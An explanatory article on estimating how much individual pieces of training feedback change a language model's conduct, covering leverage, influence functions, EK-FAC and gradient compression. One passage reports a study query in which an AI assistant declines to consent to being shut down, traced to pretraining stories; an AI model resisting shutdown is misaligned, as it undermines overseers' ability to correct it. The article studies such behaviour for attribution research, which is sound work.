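# Estimating which small parts of training feedback most change a model's overall conduct

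## What it means for feedback to have leverage

Developers teach large language models how to behave by giving them feedback: example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, or numerical rewards. A training run can use many thousands of pieces of feedback, and some change the finished model far more than others. The leverage of a piece of feedback is, roughly, how much the model's overall conduct would change if a developer altered that piece. Estimating leverage is useful when a developer can check or correct only a small part of the data, or when a model picks up an unwanted habit and nobody knows which part of training produced it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for instance, traces a model's growing tendency to mention goblins to a reward that the company applied only when training a "Nerdy" personality, although goblins also appeared in answers without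 that personality.

### What counts as feedback

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The stages after that, called post-training, differ in what they use as feedback.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating, and training raises the probability that the model gives that response.

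Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with the second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO also generates no new responses during training. Its dataset therefore stays the same however the model changes.

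In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to one question and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training and go straight to RL when a program can check the answer.

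So "altering the feedback" can mean replacing a demonstration, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, or changing a reward.

### Why an update on one prompt changes answers to others

All these stages change the model in the same basic way. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. For any piece of feedback, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from what the feedback demands. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. A gradient update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

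new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. RL uses a step of the same form, but towards higher reward instead of lower loss.

A model uses the same parameters to answer different prompts, so an update on one prompt also shifts its answers to others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives a small demonstration with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one deliberately large update on an image of a 4, the network gave more probability to "4" for that image and also for an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its prediction for an image of a 0 barely changed.

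Ren breaks this side effect into factors. For a small update on example u, the change in the log-probabilities that the model assigns on another example o is approximately

−η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G is the gap between the model's current prediction on u and the target set by the feedback. K measures how similar u and o are for the model, by comparing the gradients of its outputs on each. A adjusts the result for what the model already predicts on o. If the model's prediction on u already matches the target, G is near zero and training on u changes almost nothing, however closely u resembles other situations. A large G also has little effect on o if K is small. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) extends this analysis to instruction tuning and preference tuning of language models.

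In RL, the reward multiplies each sample's effect on the model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) expresses the change in a model's output on any prompt as a sum over the training samples, each weighted by its reward and its similarity to that prompt. Part of that similarity comes from the model's features, the vectors it computes just before choosing a token. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity of these vectors across different samples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The averages were 0.61 for one small open model and 0.66 for another, which is high for unrelated text. If the features never point in opposing directions, this part of a positively rewarded update pushes hardest towards the sampled token on any prompt. Another part of the update discriminates better between contexts, so a rewarded word won't necessarily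 spread everywhere, but the results suggest that some spillover is normal.

### Leverage in a straight-line fit

The word "leverage" comes from statistics, where one simple example is fitting a straight line to five labeled data points by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, their mean is 5, and the squared deviations from it are 16, 9, 4, 1 and 100, which sum to 130.

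Raising one label by one unit changes the slope of the line by that point's deviation from the mean, divided by 130. The change is 10/130, or 0.077, for the point at 15 and −2/130, or −0.015, for the point at 3. The same edit therefore moves the slope five times as far at the outlying point as at the point at 3.

Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, describe the general tool. The hat matrix converts the observed labels into the fitted values on the line, and its diagonal entries, the hat values, show how much each fitted value moves when its own label rises by one unit. For a straight line through n points, the hat value of point i is

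hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean input. The point at 15 has a hat value of 1/5 + 100/130 = 0.97, so the line follows that label almost completely. The point at 3 has 1/5 + 4/130 = 0.23.

Hat values always add up to the number of coefficients in the model, which is 2 for a line (a slope and an intercept). In this dataset, one of the five points accounts for nearly half of that total. With inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total would still be 2, but no point would have a hat value above 0.6. Whether leverage is concentrated in a few points or spread across many therefore depends on the whole dataset. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying attention to any point whose hat value is more than twice the average, which here means above 0.8.

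The off-diagonal entries are closer to what matters for a language model, because they give the effect of one label on the fit at other inputs. The same arithmetic works for inputs outside the data. At an input of 20, raising the label at 15 by one unit raises the prediction by 1.35, more than the change to the label, while raising the label at 3 by the same amount lowers the prediction by 0.03.

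A point can have high leverage even if its existing label isn't distorting the line, because leverage measures how much the line would move if the label changed. The same complication arises in a harder form with neural networks. Suppose all five points lie exactly on one line. Deleting the point at 15 then leaves the slope unchanged, but changing its label moves the slope more than the same change to any other point's label would. Carnegie Mellon's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, has a similar example. Adding a far-out point that fitted the pattern moved the slope only from 1.96 to 2.00, while adding a point with an ordinary input and a label that broke the pattern moved it to 1.69.

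In a linear fit, the hat values depend only on the inputs, so a statistician can compute them before seeing any labels. This is not possible for neural networks, where an example's effect depends on the feedback attached to it and on the model's current answer, as Ren's gap term shows, and can change during training.

### The definition, and four choices to make first

For language models, leverage is a ratio between a change in conduct and the amount of feedback that someone altered to produce it:

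leverage = (average behaviour measure after the alteration − average without it) / amount of feedback altered

The behaviour measure is the number a study uses to represent conduct, such as the percentage of test questions that draw a harmful answer. The definition is counterfactual because it compares the actual model with the one that different training would have produced. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 percent of the test questions, and rewriting 100 chosen examples and retraining lowers this to 14 percent. The leverage of those examples, for that rewriting, is a reduction of 0.06 percentage points per example.

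That number means little until we specify what changed and how. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for scoring training data often disagree because they address different counterfactuals, and only partly because some are inaccurate. They define an example's influence as the expected change in a stated behaviour, given a stated intervention on the data and a stated training process. Dividing that change by the amount altered gives the leverage. Four choices must be made in advance.

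Leverage depends partly on the unit of feedback being measured, which can be a single example, a cluster of similar examples, a whole RL environment (a task with its own rules and scoring) or one reward signal. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses groups such as an artistic style as its units and compares the full model with one trained without the entire group. Because leverage is measured per unit, a reward signal that scores a million responses can have enormous leverage when counted as one unit but very little per response.

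Leverage also depends on how the feedback is altered. A developer can delete it, give it more or less weight, flip it (by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, say) or rewrite it. These changes can have different effects, as the regression example showed for deleting and rewriting. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between deleting and reweighting in a simple classifier of clothing images. They computed both effects exactly, so approximation error can't explain why the two rankings of training examples differed. In RL, the developer must also decide how to treat later data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replay, which keeps the later data fixed, from recollection, in which the altered model gathers new data.

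The behaviour measure needs equal care, since an example can strongly affect refusals but barely affect politeness. Many methods also need a measure that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A count of harmful answers does not, so researchers use a stand-in. For example, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, wanted to know how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, but they scored the training data by the log-probability the model assigns to a set of target responses. A ranking that is accurate for the stand-in can still be poor for the behaviour researchers want to study.

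The last choice is what to compare the result with. Nearly any alteration of the data changes a model somewhat. Deleting 5 percent of the examples shortens training, and rewriting 5 percent of the responses into refusals will probably teach some refusal whichever examples one picks. The fair comparison is therefore the same alteration applied to an equal amount of randomly chosen feedback. If rewriting 100 random examples had brought the harmful rate from 20 percent to 19, then only 5 of the 6 points in the example above would reflect the choice of examples. Luo and colleagues check separately whether an alteration moves the behaviour in the intended direction and whether it does so further than the same alteration of matched random examples. Matching the number of examples may not make the amounts equal, because 100 long responses contain more feedback than 100 short ones.

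### Why one retraining run is not enough

Two training runs on identical data generally produce slightly different models, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added parameters are random. In RL, the responses that the model samples are random too. These random choices depend on the seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much conduct varies when the feedback stays the same. The definition above uses averages to account for this variation.

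Suppose the harmful-answer rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between one altered run and one unaltered run then has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so an apparent effect of 4 points could easily be noise. With twelve runs of each kind, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Each of its filtering experiments used twelve models, trained from four initialization seeds and three shuffles of the data. Luo and colleagues instead kept the data order the same across runs, which removes that source of noise, but the results might differ with another order.

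Random variation between seeds is also why hardly anyone measures the leverage of single examples by retraining. This noise stays just as large when the slice of feedback is smaller. To detect an effect of 0.06 points from rewriting one example, with a standard error half that size, a developer would need about 20,000 runs with the original example and 20,000 with the rewritten one. Developers therefore need a method that takes less compute to find examples that are likely to have high leverage.

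### Four families of method

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour measure would change if one training example counted very slightly more in training and the model reached its new optimum. They calculate this from the trained model's gradients for each training example and for the behaviour measure, and from the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.

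Other kinds of data attribution use inputs that take less compute to obtain: gradients without the Hessian, activations (the internal numbers that a model computes while processing text), or a language model's judgement of each example. Comparing gradients estimates what one extra update on the example would do, whereas a language model's score isn't tied to any counterfactual until somebody retrains a model to test it.

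In fine-tuning experiments, researchers train an existing model on a chosen slice of feedback and measure its conduct in other situations. They look at the effect of adding the slice, compared with adding no feedback or adding a control slice.

Arguments from transitions apply to RL, where the actions of a policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state, here the model) lead from one state to the next. They concern how the total reward, or the behaviour in later states, would change if the reward or the policy changed in one state. They rely on how often the policy reaches each state and where its actions lead.

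## Influence functions: estimating one example's effect from gradients

Leave-one-out retraining measures one example's effect by deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. An influence function estimates that effect from the existing model, without retraining. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974 to study how much an estimate depends on single observations. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Before then, the largest models it had been used on were image models with about 300 million parameters.

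### Deriving the formula

Write θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and its minimum moves from θ* to a new point, θ(ε). Setting ε to 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z from the data.

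The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of J at θ*. The second leaves only ∇L(z, θ*), because the rest of its derivative contains a factor of ε. Rearranging gives the speed at which the optimum moves:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Let f be the behaviour measure. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the dot product of its own gradient with the movement of the parameters:

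influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Deleting z changes f by about −1/N times this number.

Under this sign convention, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises f and deleting it lowers f. Papers use different conventions. Many take f to be the loss on a test prompt. That loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answer in question, so an example that supports the behaviour has a negative influence under the formula above. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would raise the loss.

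The same reasoning covers rewriting an example, which takes 1/N of weight away from the old version and gives it to the new one:

change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(new) − ∇L(old))

We can check the formula on the straight-line fit with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15. Let the loss be half the squared error and let f be the slope. If all five points lie on the line, every example's loss gradient is zero, so its influence is also zero. This is correct, since deleting the point at 15 doesn't change the slope. Raising that point's label by one unit makes its gradient nonzero. The curvature of the loss in the slope direction is 130/5 = 26, so the formula gives a slope change of (1/5) × (10/26) = 0.077. This is exact because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network, the formula holds only for small changes.

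An ordinary influence score therefore estimates the leverage of reweighting or deleting an example, but not of rewriting it.

### How curvature can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.25, so the training loss rises steeply when the first parameter moves away from its best value and gently when the second does. Let the gradient of f be (1, 1), so that both parameters affect the behaviour equally. Example A has the loss gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 0.5).

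Plain dot products with the behaviour gradient give 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A looks four times as important. The inverse Hessian divides the first component by 4 and the second by 0.25:

influence of A = −(1 × 2/4) = −0.5

influence of B = −(1 × 0.5/0.25) = −2

B is now four times as important as A. Both influences are negative, so giving either example more weight lowers f. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, deleting B would raise f by about 0.002, and deleting A by about 0.0005.

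The ranking flips because the optimum balances the pulls of all the examples. Where curvature is high, the rest of the training data holds a parameter in place, so even a strong pull from one example barely moves it. In a flat direction, the rest of the data has little effect, so even a weak pull can move the parameters far. The outlying point in the line fit had high leverage for a similar reason, since no other point did much to constrain the line that far out.

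Gradient similarity is the influence score without the inverse Hessian, which leaves a dot product of gradients. Multiplied by the learning rate, it estimates the effect of training on the example for one more update, whereas an influence function estimates where training would settle if the example counted for more. TracIn, a method Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, sums these dot products over the checkpoints saved during training.

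### Turning broad conduct into a measure with a gradient

Grosse and colleagues measured behaviour by the log-probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt. In one case, the prompt asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and in the completion the assistant declined. They searched for pretraining text that made this completion more likely. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. A fine-tuned model wrote the completion, but the calculation used the pretrained model, so the calculation can't show what the feedback in fine-tuning contributed.

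The log-probability of one completion is a narrow measure, and a high score may reflect the completion's wording as much as the attitude it expresses. A count of bad answers over many prompts is much broader, but it has no usable gradient because it doesn't change smoothly with the parameters.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, met this problem when they studied grammar. Their tests are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, one grammatical and one not, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In place of accuracy they used the margin m, the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the loss

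−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient weights each pair's margin, m, by σ(−m). The weight is about 0.05 for a pair the model gets right by a margin of 3, 0.5 for an undecided pair, and 0.95 for a pair it gets wrong by 3. The measure therefore concentrates on weak preferences, which a change in the data is most likely to reverse. Averaged over several hundred pairs, it measured a whole grammatical phenomenon. A developer could build the same kind of measure for conduct by pairing a good and a bad answer to each prompt.

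Without such pairs, a developer can sample answers from the trained model and have a judge (a person or another model) score them. Let r(y) be the judge's score for answer y, for instance 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Each score is fixed, but the probability of each answer varies smoothly with the parameters, so the expected score has a gradient:

gradient of the expected score = average over sampled answers of r(y) × ∇ log p(y | prompt)

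In practice, f is then a weighted sum of the sampled answers' log-probabilities, where each weight is the answer's score, usually minus the mean score to reduce noise. If one of four answers is harmful, its weight is 0.75 and the other three each have a weight of −0.25. A training example with a large positive influence on f makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the other three. Averaging f over many prompts makes it a broader measure of the model's conduct.

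Rare conduct is difficult to measure this way. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 contains no harmful answers about 90 percent of the time, and all the weights are then zero. Any mistakes the judge makes also cause errors in the gradient.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, point out that an exact calculation, even where possible, can take more compute than retraining, while approximating it adds error to something that is already an approximation. The compute needed for their alternative depends on the size of the dataset instead of the model, but the method only works for models that stay close to linear throughout training.

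Multiplying the behaviour gradient by the inverse Hessian first saves a lot of computation, because the product is the same for every training example. A developer computes it once per behaviour and then takes one dot product per example. Koh and Liang found this product with an iterative method that avoids writing out the Hessian. The method can take thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

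Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC instead. This method starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and therefore never has negative curvature. It then simplifies in three stages:

- It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer.
- It splits each block into two much smaller matrices. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the loss gradient at its output. If these two quantities are statistically independent, the block factorises into a matrix A, which describes how the layer's input activations vary together, and a matrix S, which does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting A and S is enough to invert the block.
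- It corrects the result. The eigenvectors of A and S define a set of directions in parameter space, and EK-FAC measures the actual average squared gradient along each one instead of relying on the independence assumption for those values.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while A has 1 million and S has 16 million. K-FAC is the same method without the correction. Grosse and colleagues report that EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

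They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and left out the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives some idea of how much this omission matters. In a model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, attention accounted for 25 percent of the parameters and 14.5 percent of the total influence. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper calls this loss insubstantial, which seems to understate it.

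Once the inverse Hessian is handled, the bottleneck is computing the training gradients. Doing this for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried narrowing the search to the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses examples that are related in meaning but not in wording. Their other solution was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them as it was computed. Post-training datasets are far smaller, so a full pass over them is more practical.

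Storing the training gradients would let a developer study new behaviours later without another pass over the training data. Full gradients are too large to store, but random projection can shorten them. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which produces a much shorter list of numbers and approximately preserves the dot products between gradients.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built a method called TrackStar on this idea. They used it on an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages, reducing each gradient to 65,536 numbers. TrackStar treats the gradients of the query and of the training example in the same way:

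1. It divides each component by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't dominate.
2. It applies the random projection.
3. It multiplies by R^(−1/2), where R records how the projected gradients vary together and stands in for the Hessian. R includes gradients from the queries as well as the training data, which plays down whatever all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template.
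4. It scales the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two results. Scaling to length 1 stops examples with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list. It also removes the size of the effect, so the score can rank examples but can't estimate how far the behaviour measure would move. A developer who wants to measure leverage as change per example needs the unscaled influence or a retraining run.

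*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses gradients much further. Instead of projecting at random, it chooses which directions to keep. It uses EK-FAC to find a promising set of directions and principal component analysis to find the best combinations of them, then stores only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer matrix. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces one example's gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, so the gradients of a million training examples would fit in about 116 gigabytes instead of 62 petabytes. Computing and storing each compressed gradient takes about a quarter of a second on a single GPU, or roughly three days for the million.

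On GPT-2, which is small enough to retrain, the compressed scores predicted retraining results better at 96 kilobytes per example than competing methods did at 1,536 kilobytes. Accuracy was measured by the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on different subsets. The larger models were tested only for whether compression preserved the EK-FAC ranking. That test can't show whether EK-FAC itself ranks the training examples of a 32-billion-parameter model well.

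### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that there is only one. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, because developers often stop training early and a network with more parameters than examples can have many minima. The Hessian may then have zero eigenvalues, which make it impossible to invert, or negative eigenvalues, which reverse the sign of an example's effect along some directions.

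The usual fix is to use the Gauss-Newton Hessian and add a positive number λ, the damping, to every eigenvalue. This makes the inverse well defined, but it can also change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, damping of 1 raises the curvatures from 4 and 0.25 to 5 and 1.25, so the influences of A and B both have size 0.4. With any larger λ, A ranks first again, and as λ grows the ranking approaches that of gradient similarity, which uses plain dot products.

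Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined how far practical scores depart from leave-one-out retraining, and why. They split the discrepancy into five parts:

- **Warm start:** the formula describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, while retraining begins again from the initial ones.
- **Proximity:** damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters.
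- **Non-convergence:** if training stopped early, any further training changes the model, whichever example is missing.
- **Linearisation:** the formula extends a straight line from ε = 0, although the true response curves.
- **Solver error:** the inverse-Hessian calculation is itself approximate.

All five were small in logistic regression, which has a single minimum. In neural networks, the first three were much larger than the last two. The first three arise because the formula describes a different intervention from the one that retraining carries out, while the last two are errors in the ordinary sense.

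Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it for the removal of an example, one starts from the trained model and searches for parameters that raise the loss on that example, with separate penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes a trained model that has partly unlearned one example but otherwise changed as little as possible.

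The researchers tested this on five image-classification networks, deleting 20 training examples for each, one at a time. The correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation between the estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, though some rank correlations were lower (0.52 for one network). Twenty deletions give only a rough correlation, but the gap between the two ranges is too wide for the small sample to explain.

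Whether this justifies using influence functions depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabeled examples doesn't require a forecast of retraining, and that influence functions are right to exclude the effect of longer training, a nuisance that leave-one-out results include. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to understand a finished model. It helps less if a developer intends to fix the data and train again, because the PBRF stays close to the old model and the retrained one may not. Grosse and colleagues, who checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, acknowledge that they leave this problem unsolved and expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training.

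Linearisation error grew sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once, so adding up single-example scores can misjudge the joint effect of a group. The derivation also holds the rest of the dataset fixed. In online reinforcement learning, it therefore describes retraining on the data already recorded and leaves out the different data that a changed model would generate.

### What the top-ranked examples contain

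Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores roughly followed a power law, with a small fraction of sequences scoring far higher than the rest. But the total influence on a typical completion was spread over many sequences, rather than coming from a handful that the model had memorised. Influence was also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training sequence had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and reversing that order reduced its influence to close to zero.

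Training examples that strongly influence a behaviour may not resemble it, so reading the top examples can be a misleading way to check a ranking. Chang and colleagues traced factual answers to pretraining text and found that BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. But the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the correct answer more when the model took one further training step on them. Many of these passages didn't state the fact and seemed to strengthen general expectations, such as which names or places are common answers to that type of question.

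In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled experiment on this issue. They chose a property they could detect automatically in text, either one of four grammatical constructions or the two names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, appearing together. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the property. The grammar models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and another model, used for facts, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They limited the main analysis to test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences are the likely source of those answers. For each item, they scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

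They ranked sentences by a contrast, the influence on the correct test sentence minus the influence on an incorrect twin. The methods were gradient similarity, TrackStar without its optimizer correction, and K-FAC. The researchers chose K-FAC over EK-FAC because the eigenvalue correction hardly helped. In a smaller comparison, the average share of top-ten sentences with the property was 56.1 percent with it and 55.9 percent without. These are the shares for the grammar model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

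| Construction | Test items | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best on all four constructions, averaging 54 percent. Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest, but in their own figures it scores well above TrackStar on questions, and the two have nearly the same average, about 40 percent. On facts, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, though no method exceeded 35 percent on the general corpus or 26 percent on Wikipedia. BM25, which uses no gradients, scored 100 percent on reflexives, where the test sentence contains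 the word to look for. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse everywhere else.

Most of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could offer support because it also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. In the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for a fact contained both names, and 66 percent contained just one. About 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a large share of the score.

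The experiment's percentages are probably less precise than they look. Each model was trained once, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders, so some of the difference between them is chance or a side effect of the filtering. On reflexives, for example, the full model alone got 354 items right, while the filtered model alone got 103 right. For Wikipedia facts, the numbers were 261 and 158. The automatic filter for questions was also unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, 62 percent of the sentences it picked out had the construction, and it found 62 percent of the sentences that had it.

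For reflexives and for words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone, without the contrast, recovered far fewer sentences with the property. A developer tracing an unwanted habit would have the same difficulty, because the log-probability of a bad answer also depends on its topic, length and style. Subtracting the influence on a good answer to the same prompt removes much of the influence that the two answers share.

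Dai and colleagues found the same pattern with EK-FAC and 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, at most 34 percent of the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences contained the construction itself, and the share was below 19 percent for all but one. Retraining without 60,000 influential sentences that lacked the construction reduced accuracy more than retraining without matched random sentences, so the sentences that lacked it were not just ranking errors. Someone who kept only the top-ranked examples that visibly resemble the behaviour could therefore discard many that help produce it.

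## Small sets of examples whose joint effect is large

A developer who can alter 100 training examples wants the 100 that together change the model most. Taking the 100 with the highest influence scores gives that set only if the examples' joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that additive scores reduce the search to a ranking, which over-counts near-duplicates. A ranking can also miss the most powerful set completely.

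### Why single-example scores don't add up

Suppose a fact appears in two identical documents and a model needs only one of them to learn it. Leave-one-out retraining gives each document a score of zero because the model still learns the fact from the other, even though it would not learn the fact if both were deleted.

Something similar happens when fitting a line by least squares. With four points at inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, all labelled 0, and two identical points at input 15 labelled 10, the slope is 0.781. Deleting one of the duplicates lowers it only to 0.769, because the other still keeps the line high at that end. Deleting both lowers it to 0. The two single deletions add up to a change of 0.024, about a thirtieth of the joint effect. The influence formula estimates a change of only 0.006 for each duplicate, which ranks them below the other four points even though they are the pair with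 the largest joint effect.

When a developer adds data, the error goes in the opposite direction. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that two near-duplicates can each look valuable even though adding both does little more than adding one. Examples can also reinforce each other. The same researchers show that in logistic regression, two similar inputs with different labels help a classifier more together than their separate effects suggest, because the pair marks the boundary between the classes.

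Effects within a group can also cancel. If half of a group raises a model's harmful-answer rate by 5 points and the other half lowers it by 5, the group's total effect is zero, but removing only one half would change the model a lot. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, looked for such differences within groups of training examples for a handwritten-digit classifier. They drew 100 random groups, each a tenth of the training set, and split each group into two clusters, putting examples with similar estimated effects together. They then compared how the two clusters affected the loss on each digit. The median cosine similarity between the clusters' effects was −0.03, so the effects were mostly unrelated. In one group that the paper shows in detail, the clusters pushed the loss on several digits in opposite directions.

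### The smallest decisive set

How little data would a developer have to drop to reverse a conclusion? Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, gave this question an exact form for studies in economics. Let φ be the result of an analysis, and let Ψ(α) be the largest increase in φ that anyone could cause by dropping at most a share α of the data:

Ψ(α) = max [φ(data without S) − φ(all data)], over all sets S containing at most a share α of the data

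If the conclusion reverses once φ has risen by more than Δ, the answer is

α* = the smallest α for which Ψ(α) > Δ

For a language model, φ could be the rate of harmful answers, and Δ could be the difference between the current rate and the highest rate the developer would accept.

An exact search is rarely possible. There are more than a billion ways to drop 4 points out of 400, and testing them all would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Broderick and colleagues instead compute an influence score for every point, sort the scores, and drop points from the top until the predicted change exceeds Δ. They then repeat the analysis without those points. If the conclusion reverses, the set is decisive, even if the scores were rough. If it doesn't, a decisive set of that size may still exist, because the search adds up individual scores and so misses duplicates. To lower the slope in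 the six-point example, the search would start with the points at 4 and 3.

One of their examples is a trial of small loans covering about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to 0.40. Removing 15 households, less than 0.1 percent of the sample, changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain. The change of sign is not very surprising, because the original estimate was indistinguishable from zero, but it is surprising that removing 15 households produced a significant result.

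An estimate can have a small standard error and still depend heavily on a small fraction of the data. The standard error is σ/√N, where σ measures how widely the scaled influence scores vary, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. The effect of dropping the most influential 1 percent does not shrink, because the number of points dropped grows with the dataset. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the top 1 percent moves the estimate by about 0.027σ. With a million data points, an estimate of 0.02σ is 20 standard errors from zero, but dropping 1 percent of the data would reverse its sign.

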